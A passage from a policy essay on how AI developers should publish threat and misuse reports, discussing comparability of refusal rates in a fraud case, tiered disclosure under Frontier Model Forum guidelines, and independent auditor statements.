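Misuse figures would be even harder to compare, because attackers choose which company to target and what to ask for. Even the 47% and 8% in the fraud case aren't a fair comparison of the two models, since a classifier blocked requests only in chat and the group may have sent each model different requests. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. The best remedy would be for one outside tester to plant the same accounts with several developers. Until then, readers should mainly compare a company with its own past results, and only if its definitions haven't changed.

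The most serious objection is that companies could use tiers as an excuse to publish very little. Under the forum's own guidelines, if a test finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only a general finding, such as the level of risk. That may be right for biological weapons, but if companies applied the same approach to threat reports, they would describe the campaigns their safeguards stopped in detail and the ones they missed only vaguely.

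Developers are unlikely to correct this on their own. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 transparency index all scored near the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the minimum for the public version. The developer should also decide who gets each field before it knows the outcome of a case, so that it can't keep a refusal rate private just because it is 8%.

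Each public entry should list what the developer withheld, as the fraud entry does. The auditor could then add a statement like the ones STREAM recommends. For the fraud case, it might read: "We have seen the detector's settings and the prompts. Publishing either now would help attackers. The developer also left out that it had known about the gap since January, and we see no security reason for that."
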